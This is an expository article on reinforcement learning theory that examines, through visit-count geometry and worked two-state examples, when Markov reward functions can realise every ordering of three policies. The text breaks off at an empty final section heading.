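# Can a reward function put any set of policies in any order?

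## Policies, rewards and what it means to order policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent acts in an environment one step at a time and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A person chooses the reward function, which is the rule that produces these numbers. A learning algorithm then looks for a policy, a complete rule of behaviour, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Every policy collects some amount of reward on average, so a reward function ranks all the policies as well as picking out a best one.

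Designers often have a ranking in mind before they have a reward function. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot ranks taking the parcel round by the corridor (A) above staying at the dock (B), and B above taking the parcel straight through a room full of people (C), and wants a reward function that produces this ranking. Reward functions can produce every strict order (one without ties) of three policies exactly when the three vectors recording how often each policy takes each action in each state do not lie on one straight line. When a list of policies is long compared with the size of the environment, most of its possible orders usually cannot be produced by any reward function.

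### Why a designer would want an ordering

The question goes back to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which presents it as a thought experiment with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first decides what she wants Bob to do, then has to turn that wish into a reward function, because Bob learns only from reward. To ask whether a reward function can always express what Alice wants, we need a way to describe her wish without mentioning reward. The paper proposes three such descriptions, one of which is an ordering of policies.

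In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) begin their case for orderings with a textbook grid world, four cells by three, with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour there, but it doesn't specify whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever, which most designers would care about. They add the more practical reason that training sometimes cannot find the optimal policy. The designer then ends up with a policy from further down the ranking, so the order of the decent but suboptimal policies matters a good deal.

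### The environment, the policy and the reward

The standard model is the finite Markov decision process. Without its reward function, it has five parts:

- a finite set $S$ of states the agent can be in;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- a transition rule $T$, which gives the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a start distribution $I$, which gives the probability of beginning in each state;
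- a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. The discount factor stays fixed along with the rest of the environment, which is also how Abel and colleagues treat it. (Subramani and colleagues count it as part of the objective, which hands the designer one more number to adjust.)

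A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, so an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies.

A Markov reward function assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to each state and action, regardless of what happened earlier, so it can be written as a table with $|S||A|$ entries. If the reward should also depend on the next state, a designer can average it over the possible next states without changing any policy's expected return. The table cannot reward a left turn only when the previous turn was also to the left, unless the state records the previous turn. Abel and colleagues accept this restriction partly because Markov rewards are the norm in the field, and partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that rewards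 on whole histories may be a poor target for learning.

The return of one run through the environment is the discounted sum of its rewards, $R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$, and the expected return $J(\pi)$ is the average return over all the runs $\pi$ can produce. Policy $\pi$ ranks above $\pi'$ in the policy ordering when $J(\pi) > J(\pi')$. A reward function realises a designer's ordering of a list of policies if their expected returns fall in that order. Policies the designer did not list may rank anywhere.

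A reward function ranks policies by expected return, which is a number, so it cannot put policy A above B, B above C and C above A. Some consistent rankings are also impossible to produce, and these are the more interesting cases.

### Visit counts

To find those failures it helps to describe a policy by what it does over time. The visit counts of a policy are the expected discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state:

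$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

There is one such number for every pair of state and action, so $F(\pi)$ is a vector with $|S||A|$ entries, the same length as the reward table. Its entries add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent takes exactly one action at each step. Many researchers call $F(\pi)$ an occupancy measure, and some multiply it by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to one, which doesn't change how policies are ordered.

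*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) includes a small environment that illustrates this. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1, whichever state the agent is in. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is 0.5. The policy $\pi_{ij}$ takes action $i$ in state 0 and action $j$ in state 1. There are four such policies, and their visit counts are easy to calculate by hand.

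The policy $\pi_{00}$ always takes action 0. At the first step the agent is in state 0 or state 1 with equal chance, which puts 0.5 on the pair (0,0) and 0.5 on the pair (1,0). From the second step on, the agent stays in state 0, so the weights of those steps (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1) all go to (0,0). The totals are 1.5 for (0,0), 0.5 for (1,0) and 0 for the other two pairs.

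Policy $\pi_{01}$ keeps the agent in its starting state. With probability one half, the agent starts in state 0 and takes action 0 forever, so the discounted visit count for (0,0) is $0.5 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots) = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The same calculation gives 1 for (1,1).

Policy $\pi_{10}$ changes state at every step. The two states are equally likely at the start, so they remain equally likely at every step, and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) get 1 each. Policy $\pi_{11}$ mirrors $\pi_{00}$, putting 0.5 on (0,1), from the runs that begin in state 0, and 1.5 on (1,1).

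| Policy | What the agent does | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{00}$ | goes to state 0 and stays | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\pi_{01}$ | stays where it started | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\pi_{10}$ | switches state every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\pi_{11}$ | goes to state 1 and stays | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to 2, as it should with $\gamma = 0.5$.

If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, their visit-count vectors are identical, and no reward function can rank one above the other. Abel and colleagues give this as their simplest example of a preference that no reward function can express. It cannot happen in the two-state environment, because every run is equally likely to start in either state.

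### Expected return is linear in the reward

Visit counts matter because expected return depends on a policy only through them. The derivation is short, and Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write it out in full. Begin with the definition of expected return and move the average inside the sum over time:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, E[R(s_t,a_t)].$$

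The average reward at step $t$ is the reward of each pair, weighted by the probability of that pair at step $t$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\, R(s,a).$$

Now swap the two sums. This is legitimate because a finite table of rewards is bounded and the discount makes the series converge. The reward does not depend on $t$, so it comes out in front, and what remains is the visit count:

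$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a) = R \cdot F(\pi).$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as splitting $J$ into two steps. The first maps a policy to its visit counts and does not involve the reward. The second maps those counts linearly to the policy's value. The complications of the environment, such as chance, delay and loops, affect only the first step, and a designer who changes only the reward can change only the second.

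Take the reward table that Skalse and colleagues use in their example: $R(0,0) = 0$, $R(0,1) = 3$, $R(1,0) = 2$, $R(1,1) = 1$. The four expected returns are

- $J(\pi_{00}) = 1.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$
- $J(\pi_{01}) = 1 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$
- $J(\pi_{10}) = 1 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 5$
- $J(\pi_{11}) = 0.5 \times 3 + 1.5 \times 1 = 3$

so the ordering has $\pi_{10}$ on top, then $\pi_{11}$, then $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ in a tie. Raising $R(1,1)$ from 1 to 2 breaks the tie. The returns become 1, 2, 5 and 4.5, which is the strict order $\pi_{10}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{00}$ from best to worst.

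Linearity also lets a designer write a desired ordering as linear inequalities in $R$. The difference in $J$ between two policies is $J(\pi) - J(\pi') = R \cdot (F(\pi) - F(\pi'))$, so a table $R$ puts A above B above C exactly when both $R \cdot (F(A) - F(B)) > 0$ and $R \cdot (F(B) - F(C)) > 0$.

Many tables satisfy the same inequalities. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the ordering. So does adding the same constant to every reward, because this raises every policy's return by that constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$. A single reward value, such as 7, therefore has no meaning on its own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the wording of a sentence and the preference over policies to its meaning, so two different tables can express the same preference.

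### Why the visit counts lie in a flat space

The two-state vectors have four entries each, but the entries are not free to vary independently. Whatever the policy, the discounted number of visits to a state has to match what flows into it:

$$\sum_{a} F(s',a) = I(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\, F(s,a).$$

The left side counts all visits to $s'$. On the right, $I(s')$ accounts for runs that begin there, and the sum covers every later arrival, discounted once more because it comes one step after some earlier state and action. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) takes these equations from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, along with the converse, that any vector without negative entries that satisfies them is the visit-count vector of some policy.

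There is one equation per state, and none follows from the others, so each removes one dimension. The visit counts of all policies therefore lie in a flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional analogue, not necessarily through the origin) of at most $|S||A| - |S| = |S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. They fill a solid shape with flat sides in this space, and every corner is the vector of a deterministic policy.

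For two states and two actions the bound is 2, so the four vectors in the table lie in one plane. Call the count for (0,1) $u$ and the count for (1,0) $v$. The flow equations then fix the other two counts: (0,0) gets $1 - 2u + v$ and (1,1) gets $1 + u - 2v$. In the coordinates $(u,v)$, the policies sit at

- $\pi_{00}$: (0, 0.5)
- $\pi_{01}$: (0, 0)
- $\pi_{10}$: (1, 1)
- $\pi_{11}$: (0.5, 0)

which are the corners of a kite. Substituting into $R \cdot F$ gives

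$$J = R(0,0) + R(1,1) + p\,u + q\,v,$$

with $p = R(0,1) + R(1,1) - 2R(0,0)$ and $q = R(1,0) + R(0,0) - 2R(1,1)$. The first two terms are the same for every policy. So of the four numbers in the reward table, only the two combinations $p$ and $q$ have any influence on the ordering. They define a direction in the plane, and the ordering is the sequence in which a straight line, sweeping across the plane in that direction, meets the four points. The table with entries 0, 3, 2, 1 has $p = 4$ and $q = 0$. The line moves along the $u$ axis and meets $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ together (hence the tie), then $\pi_{11}$, then $\pi_{10}$.

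Skalse and colleagues reach the same bound by modifying the reward with potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Potential shaping assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, then adds to $R(s,a)$ the discounted average of $\Phi$ at the next state minus $\Phi$ at the current one. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount. In the two-state environment, setting $\Phi(0) = 0$ and $\Phi(1) = 2$ changes the reward table from 0, 3, 2, 1 to 0, 4, 0, 0, and the expected returns from 1, 1, 5, 3 to 0, 0, 4, 2. The original table, with its three different nonzero rewards, thus ranks policies in the same order as a single reward of 4 for moving from state 0 to state 1.

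A designer thus has fewer effective choices than the table has entries, while the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so some orderings are probably impossible to produce. Abel and colleagues proved that in some environments there are policy orderings that no Markov reward function can produce. Abel and Ho restate the companion result for acceptable sets (sets of policies that should all rank above every other policy) as though it held in every finite environment, which is too broad. In an environment with a single state, each deterministic policy repeats one action forever, so the designer can set each policy's return separately and produce any acceptable set or ordering.

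Skalse and colleagues also discuss the one-state case, in an appendix to their paper on reward hacking, where optimising one reward function leads to a poor return under another. The appendix has a diagram of all thirteen ways to order three policies, ties included. They note that in general some of these orderings might not be representable, their word for realisable, but that all thirteen are representable for three deterministic policies in a three-armed bandit, which is one state with three actions. The appendix gives no rule for telling whether the same is true of three particular policies in an environment with more states.

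## Three policies: when every ordering is possible and when it is not

Reward functions can produce all six strict orders of three policies A, B and C exactly when $F(A)$, $F(B)$ and $F(C)$ do not lie on one straight line. This holds for both deterministic and randomised policies in a finite environment with a fixed discount factor.

With only two policies, the designer can put either one first as long as their vectors differ. The reward table $R = F(A) - F(B)$ puts A above B, because the difference in return is then $R \cdot (F(A) - F(B))$, the squared length of a nonzero vector. The table $-R$ puts B above A. With three policies, some orderings can be impossible even when all the vectors differ.

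### Choosing the three returns

Suppose that the three vectors are not collinear, and pick any three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ as the returns that A, B and C should have. The designer needs a table $R$ with

$$R \cdot F(A) = a, \qquad R \cdot F(B) = b, \qquad R \cdot F(C) = c.$$

These are three linear equations in $|S||A|$ unknowns, the entries of the table. They have a solution for every choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ if the vectors $F(A)$, $F(B)$ and $F(C)$ are linearly independent, meaning that $\alpha F(A) + \beta F(B) + \delta F(C)$ is the zero vector only when $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are all zero.

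For vectors in general, this is a stronger condition than not being collinear. The points (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) form a triangle, and yet (1,1) is the sum of the other two. Visit counts cannot behave like this, because the entries of every visit-count vector add up to the same total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose that some combination $\alpha F(A) + \beta F(B) + \delta F(C)$ is the zero vector. Adding up its entries gives $(\alpha + \beta + \delta)/(1-\gamma) = 0$, so the coefficients add up to zero. If $\alpha$ were not zero, we could divide by it and get

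$$F(A) = -\frac{\beta}{\alpha} F(B) - \frac{\delta}{\alpha} F(C),$$

where the two weights on the right add up to one. A weighted sum of two vectors with weights adding to one lies on the line through them, so the three vectors would be collinear after all. The same argument works for $\beta$ and $\delta$. All three coefficients are therefore zero, the vectors are linearly independent, and the equations have a solution. Handing out the returns 3, 2 and 1 in each of the six possible ways then produces the six strict orders.

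Because the designer can choose the returns freely, they can set the gaps between policies as well as the order. One reward table puts A slightly above B and both far above C, and another spaces the three evenly.

The two-state environment shows the calculation at work. Take the policies $\pi_{00}$ (go to state 0 and stay), $\pi_{01}$ (stay where you started) and $\pi_{11}$ (go to state 1 and stay). Their visit counts turn the three equations into

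- $1.5\,R(0,0) + 0.5\,R(1,0) = J(\pi_{00})$
- $R(0,0) + R(1,1) = J(\pi_{01})$
- $0.5\,R(0,1) + 1.5\,R(1,1) = J(\pi_{11})$

There are four unknowns and three equations, so one entry is free. Setting $R(1,1) = 0$ leaves

$$R(0,0) = J(\pi_{01}), \qquad R(0,1) = 2J(\pi_{11}), \qquad R(1,0) = 2J(\pi_{00}) - 3J(\pi_{01}).$$

A designer who wants $\pi_{01}$ first, $\pi_{00}$ second and $\pi_{11}$ third can set their returns to 3, 2 and 1. The formulas then give $R(0,0) = 3$, $R(0,1) = 2$, $R(1,0) = -5$ and $R(1,1) = 0$. With these rewards, $\pi_{01}$ earns $3 + 0 = 3$, $\pi_{00}$ earns $4.5 - 2.5 = 2$, and $\pi_{11}$ earns $1 + 0 = 1$. Adding 5 to every reward removes the negative value without changing the order.

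To put $\pi_{11}$ first, $\pi_{00}$ second and $\pi_{01}$ third, the same formulas give the table 1, 6, 1, 0. Under this table $\pi_{10}$, the policy that the designer left off the list, switches state at every step and earns $6 + 1 = 7$, well above the 3 that $\pi_{11}$ earns. The three listed policies are in the requested order, but an agent that maximises return would learn $\pi_{10}$ instead.

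### Turning the reward through a full circle

There is also a geometric proof that shows which of the six orders are next to each other. Three points that are not collinear span a plane, and only the part of $R$ along this plane affects the differences in return between the three policies. This part is a two-dimensional arrow. Changing its length scales all the differences equally, so the order depends only on its direction. We can therefore go through all the possible orders by turning the arrow through a full circle.

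A and B tie when the arrow is at right angles to the triangle's side from $F(A)$ to $F(B)$. This happens in exactly two opposite directions. Each of the other two sides also gives two directions, and since no two sides of a triangle are parallel, all six directions are different. They divide the circle into six arcs. No pair ties inside an arc, so the order there stays the same. Crossing from one arc into the next reverses only the pair that ties at the border.

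No two arcs give the same order. The shorter way round from one arc to another crosses at most three borders. The two borders for any pair of policies are half a turn apart, so up to three borders in a row all belong to different pairs, and each crossing reverses a different pair. Any two arcs therefore disagree about at least one pair. There are six arcs and six strict orders, so each order gets one arc.

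When the arrow points along a border, exactly two policies tie. The third cannot tie with them, because a nonzero arrow in the plane cannot be at right angles to two sides of the triangle at once. An arrow of length zero makes all three policies equal. That gives six strict orders, six orders with one tied pair and one three-way tie. These thirteen are all the ways to order three policies, and they are all possible under the same condition as the six strict orders.

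In the two-state environment, the arrow is the pair $(p,q)$ introduced earlier. Apart from a shared constant, the returns are 0 for $\pi_{01}$, $q/2$ for $\pi_{00}$ and $p/2$ for $\pi_{11}$. The three policies are therefore in the same order as the numbers 0, $q$ and $p$.

| Angle of $(p,q)$ | Order, best to worst | Tie at the end of the arc |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$ | $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{00}$ |
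| 45° to 90° | $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{01}$ | $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{01}$ |
| 90° to 180° | $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{11}$ | $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ |
| 180° to 225° | $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{00}$, $\pi_{11}$ | $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ |
| 225° to 270° | $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{00}$ | $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{11}$ |
| 270° to 360° | $\pi_{11}$, $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{00}$ | $\pi_{01}$ and $\pi_{00}$ |

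The table with entries 3, 2, −5, 0 has $p = -4$ and $q = -2$. This gives an angle of about 207°, which is in the fourth arc, as expected.

### When the three vectors lie on one line

Now suppose that the three vectors are different but collinear. One of them lies between the other two, so we can name the policies such that $F(B) = \lambda F(A) + (1-\lambda) F(C)$ for some $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Expected return is linear in visit counts, which gives

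$$J(B) = \lambda J(A) + (1-\lambda) J(C)$$

under every reward function. If A earns more than C, then B lands strictly between them, and the same holds if C earns more than A. If A and C tie, B ties with both. Of the thirteen orderings only three are left: A, B, C from best to worst, the reverse, and all equal. B can never be strictly the best of the three, or strictly the worst. This completes the proof of the theorem, apart from the easy case in which two of the vectors coincide and the policies concerned always tie.

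The smallest example has one state and two actions. A guard robot inspects either the north gate (action 0) or the south gate (action 1) at each step, and three policies choose the south gate with probability 0, ½ and 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, their visit counts are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and their returns are $2R(0)$, $R(0) + R(1)$ and $2R(1)$. The random patrol's return is always the average of the other two, so only two strict orders are possible, both with the random patrol in the middle. A designer might well want the random patrol ranked above the other two, since an intruder cannot predict it, but no Markov reward function can do that here.

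In this environment the visit counts have dimension at most $|S|(|A|-1) = 1$, so all policies lie on a line and changing the probabilities would not help.

Collinear lists are also an exception to a theorem in the reward hacking paper. Skalse and colleagues consider any reward function and any finite set of policies in which at least two have different visit counts. They state that a second reward function always exists that orders the set differently, without reversing any strict preference of the original or making all the policies equal. Their proof resembles the turning arrow. It moves from the original reward function to its negative, avoiding reward functions under which all the policies tie, and stops where a strict preference first becomes a tie.

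The guard robot has no such second reward function. If the original reward ranks north above random above south, the only other possible orderings are the complete reversal and the three-way tie. Even a list of two policies is a counterexample to the theorem. When the policies' vectors all lie on one line, a reward can only point forwards or backwards along it, so gradually changing a reward into its negative means passing through zero, where all the policies tie. The theorem holds when the vectors are not all on one line.

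### Averaging policies and averaging their action probabilities

The guard robot makes the problem look easy to spot, since a policy that flips a coin between two actions obviously sits halfway between them. With more than one state, intuition is a poor guide. Return to the two-state environment and consider these two policies next to $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$:

- the uniformly random policy, which takes each action with probability ½ in each state;
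- the policy "stay with probability ¾", which remains in its current state with probability ¾ at each step and switches otherwise.

No reward function can rank the policy "stay with probability ¾" above both $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$, or below both. The uniformly random policy is not restricted in this way, even though its action probabilities are the average of theirs. $\pi_{00}$ always takes action 0 and $\pi_{11}$ always takes action 1, so the average is ½ everywhere.

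Both randomised policies treat the two states alike, so each makes one discounted visit to each state. The visit counts below are in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1).

| Policy | Visit counts |
|---|---|
| $\pi_{00}$ | 1.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5 |
| exact midpoint of the two | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 |
| stay with probability ¾ | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 |
| uniformly random | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

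So under every reward function, "stay with probability ¾" earns the average of what $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ earn, and it never comes first or last among the three. The uniformly random policy is not on the line through $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$, so reward functions can put it and those two policies in any of the six orders. For instance, a reward of 2 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and 1 for moving back gives 1.5 to the uniformly random policy, 1 to $\pi_{11}$ and 0.5 to $\pi_{00}$. Under the same rewards, "stay with probability ¾" earns 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1. Reversing the signs of the rewards puts the uniformly random policy last.

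A coin-flip mixture helps show where the ¾ comes from. This policy picks $\pi_{00}$ or $\pi_{11}$ at random at the start and then follows it throughout. With a fair coin, its visit counts are the average of the two policies' visit counts, because it follows each policy in half of its runs. But it is not a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, because the agent has to remember how the coin fell. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway. An agent that mixes "always go left" with "always go right" chooses a direction once and sticks to it, whereas an agent that mixes the action probabilities chooses again at every step and wanders back and forth.

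A stationary policy can nevertheless match the coin-flip mixture's visit counts. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved this for any policy with memory when the discount factor is below 1, as long as the memory resets at the start of each run. For finite environments the matching policy has a simple formula. Write $F(s,a)$ for the visit counts to match and $w(s) = \sum_a F(s,a)$ for the total number of visits to state $s$. Then

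$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{F(s,a)}{w(s)}$$

wherever $w(s)$ is positive, and anything at all in states with no visits.

The flow equations explain why the formula works. The mixture satisfies them because both of its ingredients do and the equations are linear. Substituting $F(s,a) = w(s)\,\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s)$ turns them into

$$w(s') = I(s') + \gamma \sum_{s} w(s) \sum_a \tilde{\pi}(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a).$$

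The state visits of $\tilde{\pi}$ satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution when $\gamma < 1$. So $\tilde{\pi}$ visits each state as often as the mixture does, and by construction it divides those visits among the actions in the same proportions.

For the coin flip between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$, the formula gives probability $0.75/1 = ¾$ for taking action 0 in state 0, and likewise ¾ for taking action 1 in state 1. Bayes' rule gives the same number. The two policies together make 2 discounted visits to state 0, and $\pi_{00}$ makes 1.5 of them, so an observer who finds the agent in state 0 should put probability ¾ on the coin having picked $\pi_{00}$. The right average therefore weights each policy by how much time it spends in each state, so the weights change from state to state. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, study such policies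 in much more general environments and call them "chattering" policies, a class that includes the finite mixtures of deterministic policies.

As Laroche and colleagues note, the policy that matches the coin flip between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$ depends on the discount factor. It stays with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.95, so "stay with probability ¾" is no longer on the line. The same three policies therefore allow two strict orders at a discount factor of 0.5 and all six at 0.9.

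One family of collinear triples is easy to recognise without calculation. If two policies differ in a single state, and a third randomises between them in that state and otherwise does what they do, the three are collinear. The formula changes nothing in states where the two original policies agree, so a coin-flip mixture of them is matched by a stationary policy of this kind. As the coin's bias goes from 0 to 1, the probability of choosing one policy's action over the other's also goes from 0 to 1, so every such randomised policy lies on the line.

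However, a policy's visit counts need not mix in the same proportions as its action probabilities. The policies $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ differ only in state 1. The policy that picks each action there with probability ½ has the visit counts 4/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3, which equal two thirds of $F(\pi_{00})$ plus one third of $F(\pi_{01})$.

*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a related result, the Line Theorem. Under a fixed reward function, each policy has a list of expected returns, one for each possible starting state. For policies that agree in all but one state, these lists lie on a line segment, however many actions there are. With three or more actions, the policies' visit counts can still form a triangle, so the theorem does not limit a designer who is free to choose the reward.

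Decision theory also explains why a mixture ranks between the policies it mixes. Abel and Ho describe a result by Bowling and colleagues (2023), who allow environments and policies that depend on history. In that setting, a Markov reward function can represent a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and a fifth called temporal $\gamma$-indifference. One of the four, independence, requires that someone who prefers A to C keeps that preference when both are mixed with the same option in the same proportion. Mixing both equally with A shows that A must be preferred to a coin flip between A and C, and mixing both equally with C shows that the coin flip must be preferred to C.

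A designer who wants to rank the coin flip highest is therefore violating independence. Even rewards that depend on the whole history cannot produce this ranking, so long as the agent maximises their expected sum. "Stay with probability ¾" has the same visit counts as the coin flip but produces different runs. An agent following it keeps moving back and forth, while an agent following the coin flip changes state at most once. A reward that depends on history could therefore give these two policies different returns, but a Markov reward cannot.

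### Policies with the same visit counts

When two of the three vectors are equal, their policies tie under every reward function, so no strict order of the three is possible. If the third vector is different, the designer can still place the third policy above or below the tied pair.

Two stationary policies have the same visit counts if and only if they agree in every state they reach. If they agree in those states, they produce the same runs with the same probabilities. Conversely, suppose $F(\pi) = F(\pi')$. Summing over actions shows that both policies visit each state equally often, so dividing $F(s,a)$ by the visits to $s$ gives the same action probabilities in every state they reach.

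In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues call their example of such a tie the "steady state case". The agent starts in the left of two states and never reaches the right one. There are two actions, so the environment has four deterministic policies, but they have only two distinct vectors. Any three of the policies therefore include two that share a vector and tie, so no reward function can put the three in strict order.

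In the full paper, Abel and colleagues compare the example to an axiom from Pitis that explicitly excludes such preferences. Excluding them makes sense if only what actually happens matters. But a designer may also care what a delivery robot would do if somebody carried it into a room it never enters on its own, and the expected return of the robot's normal runs doesn't depend on that. One remedy is to start some runs in that room.

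Varying the reward over time does not separate such policies either. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) treats environments with fixed-length episodes, where an adversary may choose new losses (negative rewards) for every episode and step. It represents each policy by a record of its visits at each step, so two policies with the same record are represented by the same point and have the same expected loss in each episode.

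Policies with memory can have the same visit counts as a stationary policy even though they behave differently. Laroche and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, one that loops back to the state and one that ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.5, a policy that loops exactly once and then stops has 1 discounted visit to the looping action and 0.5 to the stopping action. A stationary policy that loops with probability ⅔ at every step has the same counts, but its runs vary in length and some are long. A designer who values punctuality would prefer the policy that always stops after one loop, but no Markov reward can reflect that preference.

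Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, recall the Derman–Strauch lemma, an older result that goes further in one respect. For any policy with memory, there is a policy that uses only the current state and time and has the same probability of each state and action at every step. Remembering earlier states and actions therefore makes no difference to expected reward when the reward depends only on state, action and time.

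### Deterministic policies are never collinear

A reward function can put three deterministic policies with different visit counts in any of the six strict orders, because their visit-count vectors are never collinear. For any chosen deterministic policy, the proof uses a simple reward function that makes that policy the best one.

Let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy. Set the reward to 0 for every action that $\pi$ takes and to −1 for every other action:

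$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy $\pi$ never incurs the penalty, so $J(\pi) = 0$. For any other policy $\pi'$, $J(\pi')$ is minus the discounted number of times $\pi'$ departs from $\pi$, so it is at most 0. It equals 0 only if $\pi'$ takes the same actions as $\pi$ in every state it reaches, and then the two policies have the same visit counts. Every policy with different visit counts therefore has a strictly lower return than $\pi$.

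For $\pi_{01}$ in the two-state environment, this reward gives −1 for each change of state. The returns are 0 for $\pi_{01}$, −0.5 for $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{11}$, and −2 for $\pi_{10}$. Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction in an appendix, adapting a 2018 argument by Leike and colleagues for policies and rewards that may depend on history.

If three deterministic policies have distinct vectors, those vectors cannot be collinear. Otherwise one would lie between the other two, and its policy could never be strictly the best of the three, but the penalty reward makes it strictly the best. In any collinear triple with distinct vectors, the policy in the middle must be randomised.

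The vector of every deterministic policy is a corner of the solid shape that the visit counts fill, and a straight line can pass through at most two corners of such a shape. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with long-run averages in place of discounted sums, every deterministic policy still gives a corner and every corner still comes from a deterministic policy. This result covers environments where every policy settles into a single long-run pattern. The proof compares a policy that randomises in some state with a rule that chooses between two policies each time the agent returns to that state. The randomised policy's visits are a blend of the visits of those two policies, so its vector cannot be a corner.

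The three-armed bandit is the simplest case in which every ordering is possible. With a discount factor of 0.5, its three deterministic policies have the visit counts (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each policy's return is twice the reward of its own action, so a designer who wants the returns 3, 2 and 1 sets the rewards to 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The designer can also put the delivery robot's three policies in any order if they are deterministic, because they then behave differently from the start state and have different visit counts.

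With three policies, the fact that two behave almost identically does not by itself rule out any ordering. Abel and colleagues suggest that a reward function is unlikely to capture an ordering that places two nearly identical policies at opposite ends. That may be a fair guide for long lists of policies, but it is wrong for three.

A reward function can rank $\pi_{11}$ between $\pi_{01}$, which never leaves its starting state, and a nearly identical policy that stays with probability 0.99 at each step. A reward of −2 for moving from state 0 to state 1, −200 for moving back, and 0 for staying gives returns of 0 for $\pi_{01}$, −1 for $\pi_{11}$ and −2.02 for the nearly identical policy. This ordering relies on the very large penalty for moving back. The closer three vectors are to lying on a line, the larger the rewards have to be, relative to the differences in return they produce, to achieve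 orderings that would be impossible if the vectors were on the line.

### Which case a list of three falls into

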